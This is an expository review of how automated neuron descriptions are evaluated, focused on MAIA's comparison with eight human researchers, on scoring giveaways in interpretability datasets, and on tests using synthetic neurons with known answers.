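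The neutral images are also easy to tell apart from the positive ones, because GPT-4 writes their prompts to be unrelated to the description. For neuron 3b:379, "clock faces" would be tested against images such as buses and flowers, and a square clock would appear only by chance. GPT-4 also writes and selects the prompts, while a related model, GPT-4V, wrote MAIA's descriptions. GPT-4 may therefore interpret their phrasing slightly better than that of a terse human note, but the test doesn't measure this.

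Averaging activations across neurons gives more weight to those with a large activation range. To remove these differences in scale, the team also ranked activations by percentile, and the overall pattern stayed the same.

### Triggers and effects

All of the scores so far concern which inputs activate a neuron. A neuron also affects what the network does next, and a description can be right about the inputs but wrong about this effect, or vice versa.

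Huang and colleagues tested neuron descriptions by swapping activations. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. They ran the model on that prompt but replaced one neuron's activation with the value it has on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should change to 2001. The score is the percentage of prompt pairs for which the output changes as expected.

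The team used tasks of this kind for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together cover 80,000 of OpenAI's descriptions. Changing a single neuron was not enough in any task. The team then changed groups of neurons chosen by their descriptions. On most tasks these groups had about as much effect as random neurons from the same layers, though number neurons had somewhat more.

The team also chose groups of neurons by how closely their activations tracked the relevant tokens, and these groups had a much larger effect. So neurons that mattered were available, and the descriptions did not identify them. This makes it less likely that the descriptions failed only because the model spreads each concept over many neurons, in which case no description of a single neuron would pass.

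*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) tests each description in two separate ways. The input test resembles MAIA's. A language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passes if the feature's mean activation is higher on the first five. This test is lenient, since means of 4.1 and 3.9 would be enough to pass.

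For the output test, the researchers hold the feature at a high activation while the model continues an open-ended prompt such as "I think". They repeat this with two random features, which yields three sets of texts. A judge model then uses the description to pick which set came from the feature, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. The researchers adjust the strength of each intervention so that all of them shift the model's predictions by similar amounts, because too strong an intervention would make any model repeat a few words and reveal the answer.

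One of their features shows why both tests are needed. It activates mainly on text about competition in business and finance, but increasing its activation makes the model write about war. Together, these results suggest a feature for expressions like "trade war" and "bidding war". A description based only on exemplars would miss the connection to war.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the tests on more than 12,000 features and neurons from four language models. Descriptions written from exemplars usually did better on the input test, while those written from a feature's effect on the output usually did better on the output test, often by up to 15 to 30 percent. The same split appeared when the exemplar descriptions were the best of several candidates, selected by simulation score. Selecting for that score improved their account of what activates a neuron, but they still did worse than the output-based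 descriptions at explaining what the neuron does. Combining both kinds of evidence generally gave the best results.

EleutherAI has a related measure, intervention scoring. It compares how probable a model finds the description z after reading text generated with the feature changed and after reading ordinary text:

S = average of [log p(z | changed text) − log p(z | ordinary text)]

If the change makes the description four times as probable, S is log 4, or about 1.4. EleutherAI's paper describes a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation but doesn't respond to a simple pattern of inputs. Its detection score is only 0.6, so a test based on inputs would class it as poorly understood.

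MAIA's predictive test, like its experiments, leaves out a neuron's effects on later layers. This doesn't make the comparison with human experts unfair, because they received the same tools and task. But a tie between MAIA and the experts wouldn't show whether either had found out what the neuron is for.

### Scoring well without the description

A score is also misleading if the test data reveal the answer. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (October 2026), Chen looked for simple rules that score well while ignoring the description. Most of the data came from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores SAE features with their descriptions and scores. Chen took 500 random features of GPT-2 small, for which the site held 1,001 fuzzing runs, nearly all by a Gemini or Llama model.

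The active examples in these runs are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation. The peak falls on the ninth token in 91.3 percent of them, so that token is almost always marked in active examples and almost never in inactive ones. A rule that ignores the description and answers yes whenever the ninth token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models, which read the descriptions. Inactive examples also have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9 for active ones, and a rule that only counts the marks reached 0.969.

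Neuronpedia does not store which tokens were marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the site's code. If the actual marks in inactive examples were spread evenly at random, the ninth-token rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the models would no longer be statistically significant. The counting rule does not depend on where the marks are.

OpenAI's simulation data have a different giveaway, because the published files list the five texts with the strongest activations first. A rule that predicts activity throughout those five, and none in the rest, scored 0.227 on 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4. Chen devised this rule after seeing the data, and GPT-4 couldn't have used it because it didn't know the order of the texts. The comparison mainly shows that a score of 0.16 is weak evidence for a description.

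The models do not seem to have relied on the ninth-token rule in fuzzing either. In the few examples where that rule gives the wrong answer, just 16 for each of three models, they mostly gave the right one. Chen also built a cleaner simulation test from 49 features, with 64-token passages cut at random positions. Shuffling the descriptions between features lowered the score of a commercial model called Jev from 0.331 to 0.013, and that of an open model with 8 billion parameters from 0.194 to 0.019, so both clearly used the descriptions.

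Jev ranked the features similarly on the old and new data, with a rank correlation of 0.73. So the giveaways inflate scores, but Chen did not find that they change which features score highest. Comparing agents with people, though, depends more on identifying the best of several descriptions of the *same* feature, and there were too few data to do that reliably. The two halves of the same set of passages gave different best descriptions for between a quarter and a third of the features. With ten passages per feature, a small difference in score between a human's description and a machine's could easily be noise.

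Chen recommends publishing, next to every result, the best score that any rule achieves without using the description. Shuffled descriptions are also a useful control. They would suit MAIA's predictive test, which has no cropped passages or marks but could still allow high scores without a correct description. For example, if a neuron responds to any cluttered scene, many wrong descriptions might produce images that activate it.

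### Do model judges agree with people?

Language models now do most of the scoring, so it matters whether people would judge the descriptions the same way. Lasy and colleagues checked this on a related problem. Some language models contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The *RouterInterp* descriptions state which text a subnetwork receives, and a language model scores them with a version of fuzzing. Inactive passages have as many marked tokens as active ones do on average, which removes one of the giveaways that Chen found.

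Two people and the scoring model each judged 150 examples from 25 subnetworks of gpt-oss-20b, without seeing one another's answers. The model agreed with the people on 85.7 percent of the examples, and the people agreed with each other on 80.7 percent. Because most of this agreement could be luck, Lasy and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

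Kappa was 0.60 between the model and people and 0.49 between the two people. The second figure implies that the two people would have agreed on about 62 percent of the examples by chance. The differences between the model and the people are not statistically significant, so the model was about as consistent with a person as another person would be. That is reassuring about the model, but the two people disagreed on one example in five, so a description of this kind leaves a lot to interpretation. Some of the descriptions join several unrelated topics, which presumably makes them harder to apply than "bow ties".

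In *Explanations that Transfer*, a study of medical search, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) compared human predictions with real activations. They trained a sparse autoencoder on medical texts and had a language model describe its features. Five medical experts read 30 descriptions, each paired with a passage, and rated how likely the feature was to activate, from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". Half of the passages activated their feature. The experts' average rating had a correlation of 0.81 with whether the feature activated, and it gave the right answer for 27 of the 30 passages.

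This shows that people can use such descriptions to predict well, at least in favourable conditions. The 30 features came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, and averaging five people's ratings cancels out some individual mistakes. Bouchacourt and Brison did not report how well the experts agreed with a model judge, although the figure of 0.81 can be misread that way. Their model judge's predictions of activations, made from the same kind of description, had an average correlation of 0.44 with the real labels, but over a much wider range of features.

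The experts made three mistakes, each time predicting that a passage would not activate a feature when it did. With only 30 passages this may be chance, but descriptions that were slightly too narrow would also lead to this kind of mistake. The descriptions were based on just five passages and five search queries with the highest activations, plus two passages that did not activate the feature, while the test passages also included weaker activations.

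## The direct comparison with eight human researchers

The claim that MAIA matches human experts rests mainly on one study, in which eight interpretability researchers described neurons using MAIA's tools. Rott Shaham and colleagues compared their descriptions with MAIA's on two tests. The predictive test measured how strongly images chosen to fit a description activated the neuron, and the other measured how well people could use the description. The eight researchers did better than MAIA on five of the six main averages, in some cases only slightly.

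### How the researchers worked

MAIA described 100 neurons in each of three networks: ResNet-152, DINO and CLIP's image encoder. The team drew the neurons at random from several layers but took more from the later ones, where neurons tend to be easier to interpret. For example, 30 of the ResNet-152 neurons came from the last block and 10 from the first layer.

The eight researchers described a quarter of the neurons in each layer (about 75 in total, or nine each) and a quarter of the synthetic neurons. Each neuron received only one human description. All eight researchers knew Python. They worked in a programming notebook with the same user prompt and functions as MAIA, and gave their answers in the same format. They used a median of seven interactions per neuron, but as many as 39 for some difficult neurons.

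Giving both sides the same tools is a good way to test whether GPT-4V chooses and interprets experiments as well as a person does. If the researchers had used their own methods, their descriptions might have been better only because their tools were better.

But the study didn't test researchers working as they normally would. They had to use MAIA's functions, which don't show a network's weights or draw curves at a measured tilt, though both were important in the human study of neuron 3b:379. They also had to follow the prompt's focus on high activations, so investigating a neuron's weaker responses would have meant ignoring part of the instructions.

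### Average activations

The table shows each network's average activation on images chosen to fit the descriptions and on neutral images.

| Network | MAIA: fitting | MAIA: neutral | Researchers: fitting | Researchers: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 3.50 | 1.33 | 4.15 | 1.34 |
| DINO | 1.93 | 0.54 | 1.97 | −0.23 |
| CLIP | 3.41 | 1.75 | 3.29 | 1.89 |

For the fitting images, the researchers' average was 19 percent higher than MAIA's for ResNet-152 and almost the same for DINO, while MAIA's was slightly higher for CLIP. Rott Shaham and colleagues base their statement that MAIA is "often on par with expert predictions" on these figures.

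The neutral images change the comparison for DINO, where the researchers' descriptions separated fitting from neutral images much better than MAIA's did. The difference between the two averages is 2.20 for the researchers and 1.39 for MAIA. In the other two networks, the neutral averages are similar for the researchers and MAIA.

The scores of MAIA and the researchers differed more after Rott Shaham and colleagues normalised the activations for differences in scale. On ResNet-152, MAIA scored 1.63 and the researchers 2.34, so MAIA's score fell from 84 to 70 percent of theirs. On CLIP, where the two had nearly tied, MAIA clearly led, scoring 1.9 to the researchers' 1.4.

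### Early and late layers

The averages for whole networks hide large differences between layers. In the next table, "gap" means the average on fitting images minus the average on neutral ones.

| Layer | Neurons | MAIA: fitting | MAIA: gap | Researchers: fitting | Researchers: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, first layer | 10 | 7.28 | 3.75 | 7.83 | 4.67 |
| ResNet-152, block 1 | 15 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.46 | −0.18 |
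| ResNet-152, block 2 | 20 | 1.02 | 0.12 | 0.83 | −0.12 |
| ResNet-152, block 3 | 25 | 1.28 | 0.58 | 2.59 | 2.01 |
| ResNet-152, block 4 | 30 | 7.10 | 5.36 | 7.89 | 5.90 |
| DINO, layer 1 | 5 | 1.19 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| DINO, layer 3 | 5 | 0.81 | −0.06 | 0.55 | −0.34 |
| DINO, layer 5 | 20 | 1.33 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| DINO, layer 7 | 20 | 1.67 | 0.85 | 2.58 | 2.04 |
| DINO, layer 9 | 25 | 6.31 | 7.12 | 8.64 | 9.70 |
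| DINO, layer 11 | 25 | −1.41 | 0.43 | −0.61 | 1.88 |
| CLIP, block 1 | 10 | 2.10 | 0.03 | 1.65 | −0.50 |
| CLIP, block 2 | 20 | 2.78 | 0.39 | 2.22 | −0.59 |
| CLIP, block 3 | 30 | 2.27 | 0.57 | 2.41 | 0.45 |
| CLIP, block 4 | 40 | 4.90 | 3.51 | 4.92 | 3.63 |

MAIA usually has the larger gap in the earlier layers, and the researchers have the larger gap in the later layers. In the first layer of ResNet-152, however, the researchers have the larger gap.

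MAIA's lead in the early layers doesn't mean much, because neither side did well. In five layers, images chosen to fit the human descriptions activated the neurons *less* than neutral images did. In four of those five, images chosen to fit MAIA's descriptions activated the neurons more than neutral images did, but often only slightly, such as by 0.03 in CLIP's first block. The descriptions may have been wrong, but the test may also be poorly suited to these neurons. Almost any picture, including a neutral one of a red bus, could activate a neuron that responds to a simple texture or a slanted edge.

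In the later layers, where descriptions predict activations much better, the researchers did at least as well as MAIA. They were clearly ahead in the last three DINO layers and in block 3 of ResNet-152. In the last block of CLIP, MAIA and the researchers were almost equal. This is probably the best evidence in the table that MAIA can match an expert, because the descriptions there clearly predict activations and about ten of the neurons had human descriptions.

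Elsewhere the human figures rest on very few neurons. In block 3 of ResNet-152, they come from about six neurons, a quarter of the 25. The researchers' average for that block is 1.31 higher than MAIA's, and a single neuron with an activation 8 higher could produce that difference. In the first two DINO layers, the human figures come from only one or two neurons each.

Neurons with high activations also dominate the network averages. In DINO, layer 9 contains a quarter of the neurons but contributes 1.58 of MAIA's average of 1.93. In ResNet-152, the first layer and the last block contain 40 of the 100 neurons and account for 82 percent of MAIA's average. MAIA could describe the other 60 much better or worse without changing the average much.

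### The DINO averages do not add up

The rows of the table can be used to check the published averages. If nₗ is the number of neurons in layer l and aₗ is the average activation there, the average for the network should be

average = Σ nₗaₗ / Σ nₗ

For MAIA on DINO, this gives

(5 × 1.19 + 5 × 0.81 + 20 × 1.33 + 20 × 1.67 + 25 × 6.31 − 25 × 1.41) / 100 = 1.93,

which is the published figure. For the researchers it gives

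(5 × 0.63 + 5 × 0.55 + 20 × 0.84 + 20 × 2.58 + 25 × 8.64 − 25 × 0.61) / 100 = 2.75,

but the second version of the paper has 1.97. The same calculation comes close to the published human averages for ResNet-152 and CLIP.

The calculation assumes that the researchers described the same share of neurons in every layer. The paper gives this share as 25 percent but doesn't report how many neurons they described in each layer, and a quarter of 25 or of five is not a whole number. Rounding cannot explain the discrepancy, though, because the average stays between about 2.5 and 3.0 however one rounds the counts.

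A larger departure from 25 percent could explain it in principle. If the researchers had described three neurons in layer 9 instead of six, their average on fitting images would be close to 1.97. But their neutral average would then be about −0.48 rather than the published −0.23.

The neutral averages for DINO also have problems. Weighting the rows by the number of neurons gives −0.22 for MAIA and −0.55 for the researchers, but the paper reports 0.54 and −0.23. One possible cause is a copying mistake. In another experiment, Rott Shaham and colleagues changed MAIA's tools and tested it on the neurons that the researchers had described. The version with Stable Diffusion scored 1.98 and −0.23 on DINO, almost exactly the researchers' published scores. This could be a coincidence, and the published data are not enough to tell.

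The difference matters because MAIA and the researchers seem most evenly matched on DINO. With the recalculated average, the researchers' lead there grows from 0.04 to 0.82, and their gap between fitting and neutral images is 3.30, compared with 2.15 for MAIA. The researchers would then be well ahead in two of the three networks.

### Were the neurons the same?

MAIA's averages seem to cover all 100 neurons in each network, while the researchers' averages can cover only the quarter they described. If those neurons were easier to describe than the rest, the comparison would favor the researchers. The pool of test prompts would also differ, since the other three quarters of the neurons had no human descriptions to draw prompts from.

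The experiment with changed tools used only the neurons with human descriptions. On these, the Stable Diffusion version of MAIA averaged 3.56 for ResNet-152 and 3.62 for CLIP, compared with the researchers' 4.15 and 3.29. The researchers still lead on ResNet-152 and MAIA still leads on CLIP, so an easier set of neurons is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

When the team replaced Stable Diffusion with the newer image generator DALL-E 3, MAIA's averages on the same neurons rose to 4.64 for ResNet-152 and 4.34 for CLIP, both higher than the researchers' averages. However, the researchers had used MAIA's standard tools, and a better generator might have helped them too. DALL-E 3 also generated the images for the predictive test, so this version of MAIA had developed its descriptions with the same kind of images that the test used.

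### Can people use the descriptions?

In the second test, crowd workers used a description to pick the set of images, out of four, that strongly activates the neuron. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. Rott Shaham and colleagues report the following shares of correct answers:

| Network | MAIA's descriptions | Researchers' descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 78.5% | 85.5% |
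| CLIP | 65.2% | 69.6% |
| DINO | 67.4% | 81.2% |

Workers did far better than chance with both kinds of description, but they did better with the researchers' descriptions for all three networks. On average, they chose correctly 78.8 percent of the time with a researcher's description and 70.4 percent with MAIA's.

Some correct answers will have been lucky guesses. If workers guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, and p is the share of correct answers, then they knew the answer in (p − 0.25) / 0.75 of cases. For DINO, that is 75 percent with the researchers' descriptions and 57 percent with MAIA's.

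The published 95 percent intervals extend roughly four to six points on either side, about what 250 independent answers per network would give if ten people judged each of 25 neurons. For DINO, the intervals are 62 to 73 percent for MAIA and 76 to 86 percent for the researchers, so the difference looks reliable. The intervals overlap slightly for ResNet-152 and heavily for CLIP.

However, ten answers about the same neuron are not independent. If a description is misleading, it will probably mislead most of the ten people who read it. Statisticians allow for this by widening the interval by a factor of

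√(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of answers per neuron and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten answers and a correlation of, say, 0.3, the intervals become 1.9 times as wide. The ranges for DINO are then 56 to 79 percent and 72 to 91 percent, which overlap.

Overlapping intervals don't prove there is no difference, especially if both descriptions concern the same neurons. A better analysis would compare, neuron by neuron, how many workers answered correctly with each description. This would remove the variation caused by some neurons being harder than others. It would also show whether MAIA was slightly worse on most neurons or completely wrong about a few, which matters to anyone who wants to use it.

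The researchers' descriptions did better than MAIA's on all three networks, which makes chance a less likely explanation. If MAIA's descriptions were just as useful, the researchers would still lead on all three about one time in eight. Their lead is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### Why the two tests can disagree

On CLIP, MAIA is slightly ahead of the researchers in the predictive test and slightly behind in the test with people, but both differences are small enough to be noise. On DINO, the published averages suggest a tie on fitting images, while the researchers lead by almost 14 points in the test with people. The recalculated average of 2.75 would remove most of that conflict. But the two tests measure different things, so their results could differ even without any errors.

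One reason is that the predictive test averages activations, while the test with people only counts right and wrong answers. Suppose there are four neurons, one with activations of up to 20 and three with activations of up to 2. Method A describes the first neuron very well, so its test images have a mean activation of 16, but it gets the other three wrong and scores 0.5 on each. Method B describes the first neuron a little too broadly and scores 10, but it gets the other three right and scores 2 on each.

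Method A scores higher on the predictive test, averaging 4.4 to method B's 4.0. In the test with people, workers could identify the right set for all four neurons using method B's descriptions. With method A's, they could identify only one and would have to guess the other three, for an expected score of 44 percent.

The predictive test also uses a different reader, GPT-4, which can use a long description with several conditions that a hurried crowd worker might misread. For that reason alone, a short human label such as "bow ties" could do better with people.

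Crowd workers make mistakes even when the description is clear. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked workers to mark the images that contained simple concepts such as "lizard", and found an error rate of about 13 percent. That task differed from choosing among four sets, but the result suggests that even perfect descriptions would not score 100 percent. Oikarinen and colleagues add that tests with crowd workers may favour simple descriptions over complex ones that need specialist knowledge.

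Finally, a description can be precise enough for one test but too vague for the other. A worker who reads "animals" will choose correctly if only one of the four sets contains animals. But if the neuron responds only to dogs, the same description could lead GPT-4 to choose prompts for horses and fish in the predictive test, which would lower the average activation.

Neither test fully checks a neuron's weaker responses. Oikarinen and colleagues scored MAIA's descriptions against the whole range of activations and concluded that many were too specific because MAIA had focused on high activations. The eight researchers had the same instructions as MAIA, so their descriptions may also be too specific.

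### How much do two experts differ?

Each neuron had only one human description, so we cannot tell from the study whether MAIA's eight-point deficit is within the normal variation between experts. It would be if two researchers' scores typically differed by eight points, but if they usually differed by a point or less, MAIA would be clearly worse.

Other studies have measured agreement between people, though on easier tasks. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* reports how closely the three people who described each neuron for MILAN's dataset agreed. It measures agreement with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the wording of two texts. These crowd workers had passed a short qualification test, but they needed only about 30 seconds per neuron and ran no experiments.

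Their descriptions were a poor standard for comparing methods. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) measured how closely the wording of various methods' descriptions matched that of the human ones. Describing every neuron with the single word "depictions" scored better than any of the methods. The study suggests that the human descriptions were noisy and disagreed with each other, so a generic word was the safest match. Experts who have run seven rounds of experiments should agree more often, but how much more is unknown.

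People may also agree about what a network responds to but divide it into different concepts. In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018), annotators grouped and named activations in an image network. Pairs of annotators chose to label many of the same activations. To compare their concepts, the researchers had to look for matches between one annotator's groups and another's, and many of the matches made sense. Two experts' descriptions could likewise differ and be equally good, which is a reason to compare how well they predict activations rather than their wording.

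Getting several expert descriptions per neuron takes a lot of time, but it would be feasible for a research group. In a user study for *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 initial participants named two SAE features from five exemplars each and then predicted activations on ten further images per feature. The researchers used only two features because these took 25 minutes on average. At that pace, three descriptions for each of the roughly 75 neurons in the MAIA study would take 47 hours, and a person who also has to program experiments would probably need longer.

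### What "comparable" can mean here

The study supports the fairly modest claim that GPT-4V, given the same tools and instructions as the human researchers, wrote descriptions that were often informative and, in the last block of CLIP, predicted activations about as well as an expert's. It did this without a person choosing the experiments, which was a considerable result for a model available in 2024.

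The evidence doesn't show that MAIA and the researchers are equally good at explaining neurons. To show that, the team would have had to decide beforehand how small a difference counts as negligible, then test enough neurons to rule out anything larger. With about 25 human-described neurons per network, even a ten-point difference in the test with people could be hard to rule out. The averages also can't confirm Rott Shaham and colleagues' claim that MAIA matched the researchers "in many cases", because that claim is about individual neurons. Counting the neurons on which MAIA did better, equally well and worse would test it directly.

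The researchers' descriptions are also an imperfect standard. Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of a description is hard to measure when the true explanation of a neuron is unknown. In the early layers, the human descriptions predicted activations no better than neutral images did, so matching a human there is a very low standard. The standard is higher in the later layers, but it is still a description that one person wrote after a few rounds of experiments, with far less work than the published study of neuron 3b:379 required.

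A stronger comparison has since become cheaper. Oikarinen and colleagues found a way to choose the most informative images for crowd workers to label, which cut the cost of scoring a description across a neuron's whole activation range from about $600 to $0.72. They used this method to evaluate a version of MAIA running on the newer model GPT-4o, on 100 neurons from each of two networks, but included no human-written descriptions. Scoring one expert description for each of the 200 neurons would have added $144, not counting the experts' time. MAIA's own descriptions of the ResNet-50 neurons cost about $65 per hundred, so researchers could also run it several times on each neuron to measure how much its answers vary.

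## Tests on artificial neurons with known answers

When MAIA and a human researcher describe the same real neuron differently, there is no known answer to check them against. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* questions whether many real neurons have a single correct description, because some are polysemantic and others respond to graphical patterns that have no name. Artificial neurons avoid this problem because researchers choose what each one responds to. Tests on them can also show that an agent is better than a person, which is impossible when the person's description is the standard.

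### FIND and its text-only agent

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) took this approach before MAIA existed, using functions on numbers and text. It tested several language models as agents that choose inputs, run a function on them and read the outputs, without knowing how the function works. The table shows how often the best version, which used GPT-4, succeeded.

| Kind of function | Number | Example | Success rate |
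|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 1,000 | The absolute value of x, except in one interval | 33% |
| String | 1,000 | Reverse a word, then replace a letter | 23% (code), 82% (description) |
| Entity | 200 | How closely a word relates to road transport | 56% |
| Relation | 75 | A country's capital, except in Asia | 78% |

The entity functions are the most like neurons. Each one asks a language model, Vicuna-13B, whether a word relates to a chosen concept, and has it answer 1 for yes or 0 for no. The output is the probability of a 1 relative to both answers:

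s = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

Sixty of the entity functions respond to either of two concepts, as a polysemantic neuron might.

In one run on the road transport function, the agent first tried "cat", "dog", "fish", "tree", "car" and "house". Only "car" scored high, at 0.98. The agent then tested buses (0.98), motorcycles (0.95), bicycles (0.41), trains (0.13) and boats (0.0004), and concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles. This is close, but it wrongly includes trains, which the agent had already seen score low.

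Schwettmann and colleagues report that their best agent failed to describe 48 percent of the functions adequately. That rate depends heavily on how strict the scoring is. For string functions, the agent's code had to reproduce ten test outputs exactly, while its description only had to let another language model pick the matching example out of three, which the model could do a third of the time by guessing. Weighting the rates in the table by the number of functions gives an overall success rate of 32 percent when the code is scored and 58 percent when the description is scored.

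### Where the text-only agent failed

Some failures came from misreading good data. One numeric function stays near 9.7, drops steeply around x = 5.7 and then stays near 0.7. The agent measured it at every whole number from −50 to 50, which was enough to locate the drop. It then wrote that the function falls between −6 and 0, although it had measured 9.7 at x = 0.

The scoring can miss such a mistake. For numeric functions, it compares the true function f with the agent's code g over inputs from −128 to 128:

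error = average of (f(x) − g(x))² / average of f(x)²

An error below 0.1 counts as a success. The agent's code for this function has an error of about 0.04, because it is wrong only in a narrow region. So it passes, even though it misplaces the function's most interesting feature.

The agent also missed irregular regions. In 15 percent of the numeric functions, part of the input range returns values close to the function's average instead of the correct ones. Some of these regions are only 5 to 20 units long, in a range of 256 units. An agent that tested ten random numbers would miss a 10-unit region about two-thirds of the time. The Decoder's *AI agents could help better understand complex AI systems* also mentions that the agent missed details in noisy regions.

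Exceptions in relation functions are a similar problem. The 78 percent success rate may overstate how well the agent found them, because only two of the ten test questions for such a function concern the exception. A description that gave only the general rule could still get 80 percent.

For entity functions, the agent mainly struggled to find any word that produced a high output. It tended to start with simple words such as "apple" or "dog", which don't help identify a function that responds to arachnids or *The New York Times*, and it averaged only about four rounds of tests per function. When Schwettmann and colleagues gave it ten words to start with, two of them related to the concept, its success rate rose from 56 to 89 percent. GPT-4 did equally well when it only read the outputs for those ten words and ran no experiments. MAIA has less trouble finding inputs that produce a high output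 because it can retrieve a neuron's exemplars.

The "known" answer is only approximately right, because Vicuna doesn't follow its instructions perfectly. Words that people had associated with a concept scored 0.85 on average and unrelated words scored 0.08, but words associated with politics averaged only 0.51. The agent can observe only what the function does, so it may lose points for correctly describing an unreliable function.

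Schwettmann and colleagues call FIND a test of "necessary, but not sufficient" abilities. They report no scores for people, so the benchmark cannot show whether a human researcher would have found the exceptions the agent missed.

### MAIA's synthetic neurons

For MAIA, Rott Shaham and colleagues built synthetic neurons that respond to images. Each neuron combines two existing models. One is Grounded DINO, which finds objects that match a text prompt and is not the DINO network from the earlier comparison. The other is SAM, which traces the outlines of objects. A neuron that responds to tails works as follows:

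1. Grounded DINO draws a box around everything in the image that looks like a tail, and rates how well each box matches the prompt.
2. The neuron discards boxes with ratings below fixed thresholds.
3. SAM outlines the object in each remaining box.
4. The neuron returns the rating as its activation, along with a copy of the image in which everything except the tails is dark.

Since a real neuron returns the same kind of output, MAIA could use its usual tools and prompt. The concepts come from the descriptions that people wrote for MILAN's dataset, and the team checked by hand that the two models could find each one reliably. The paper counts 85 neurons, although its list contains 88, of three types:

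| Type | Listed | Example | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single concept | 45 | Stripes | The rating for stripes |
| A OR B | 24 | Truck OR train | The rating for whichever is present, or the mean of both |
| A only with B | 19 | Dog, if there is a leash | The rating for the dog, but only if a leash is present |

Experiments should help an agent explain the last two types of neuron. All the exemplars of the dog-and-leash neuron show both objects, but an agent can also generate images of a dog without a leash and a leash without a dog, and find that neither activates the neuron.

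The truck-or-train neuron is also difficult because most or all of its 15 exemplars may show trucks, if Grounded DINO happens to rate trucks more confidently than trains. The agent would then have to think of trains by itself, much as FIND's agent had to think of arachnids.

### MAIA and the researchers on about 21 neurons

The human researchers described a quarter of the synthetic neurons, using the same procedure as for real ones. Rott Shaham and colleagues then recruited crowd workers as judges. For each comparison, ten judges each saw the true concept and two descriptions, and chose the description that matched the concept better. For "tail", the choice might be between "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals".

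Judges preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's 73 percent of the time, and the researchers' to MILAN's 83 percent of the time. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to the researchers' 53 percent of the time. The paper concludes from this that judges slightly preferred MAIA's, and reports a 95 percent interval of ±0.001 around 0.53.

That interval is much too narrow. A quarter of 85 neurons is about 21, and ten judges for each gives some 210 answers. If n is the number of answers, p is the share that favoured MAIA and the answers are independent, the interval should extend on either side by

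1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.53 × 0.47 / 210) ≈ 0.07.

The true preference for MAIA could therefore be anywhere from about 46 to 60 percent. If judges had no preference, a result at least this far from 50 percent would occur by chance in almost 40 percent of such studies. An interval of ±0.001 would require nearly a million answers, which would have cost almost $100,000 at the study's rate of ten cents each.

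The printed figure may be a variance, the square of the standard error. The variance here is 0.53 × 0.47 / 210 ≈ 0.0012, close to the printed 0.001. The other two printed figures are also roughly the right size for variances, though they don't match exactly.

Even ±0.07 is optimistic, because ten judges comparing the same two descriptions will often agree. The last column of the next table assumes that their answers have a correlation of 0.3, as in the earlier calculation for the test of usefulness, and that the comparison of MAIA with MILAN covered all 85 neurons.

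| Comparison | Share preferring the first | Printed interval | Interval if answers are independent | Interval if they are correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIA or MILAN | 0.73 | ±0.0004 | ±0.03 | ±0.06 |
| MAIA or researchers | 0.53 | ±0.001 | ±0.07 | ±0.13 |
| Researchers or MILAN | 0.83 | ±0.0005 | ±0.05 | ±0.10 |

MAIA and the researchers both clearly beat MILAN. The data are compatible with no difference between MAIA and the researchers, but also with judges choosing the researchers 60 percent of the time or MAIA 66 percent of the time.

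The comparisons with MILAN suggest that the researchers were better than MAIA. Judges favoured the researchers over MILAN by odds of 4.9 to 1, and MAIA over MILAN by 2.7 to 1. If these odds measured quality consistently, judges would have preferred MAIA to the researchers only 2.7 / (2.7 + 4.9) = 36 percent of the time. They preferred MAIA 53 percent of the time, but the difference could be due to chance or to the different sets of neurons used in the comparisons.

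A forced choice also makes limited use of the known answer. If the truth is "truck OR train" and both descriptions mention only trucks, the judges will split about evenly, just as they would if both were right. Rott Shaham and colleagues could have asked whether each description was correct and reported the answers separately for each type of neuron. Instead, they report a single figure for all types, and more than half of the neurons have only one concept. MAIA was also about level with the researchers in the predictive test, but that test has its own difficulty detecting an omission that both descriptions share.

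### Neurons without a name for what they detect

A perfect score on these neurons wouldn't show that an agent can explain some of the hardest real ones. The concepts are mostly everyday objects, parts, colours and simple patterns, because Grounded DINO has to find them from a short text prompt. Rott Shaham and colleagues point out that Grounded DINO can't imitate edge detectors or neurons that respond to a shape shared by different objects, such as the wheel-and-spoke pattern of flower petals and bicycle tyres.

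To explain such a neuron, the agent has to notice what the petals and the tyres have in common and put it into words. A synthetic neuron's concept began as a human description, so words for it already exist.

Synthetic neurons probably also have fewer weak, unrelated responses than real ones. The thresholds remove weak matches, so a neuron built to respond to snow would not also respond weakly to dogs, as one real ResNet-50 neuron does. MAIA's focus on high activations therefore does little harm to its results on synthetic neurons.

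### Object recognisers with planted dependencies

Li and colleagues planted known answers in larger systems to test SAIA, the later agent that checks its conclusion on new images before it stops. They built 130 object recognisers whose scores also depend on a condition besides the object. One recognises ties but gives its full score only if the wearer is a man. Grounded DINO scores the object, and the recogniser reduces that score if a second model doesn't find the planted condition. The 18 kinds of condition include colours, materials, backgrounds and a person's age or gender.

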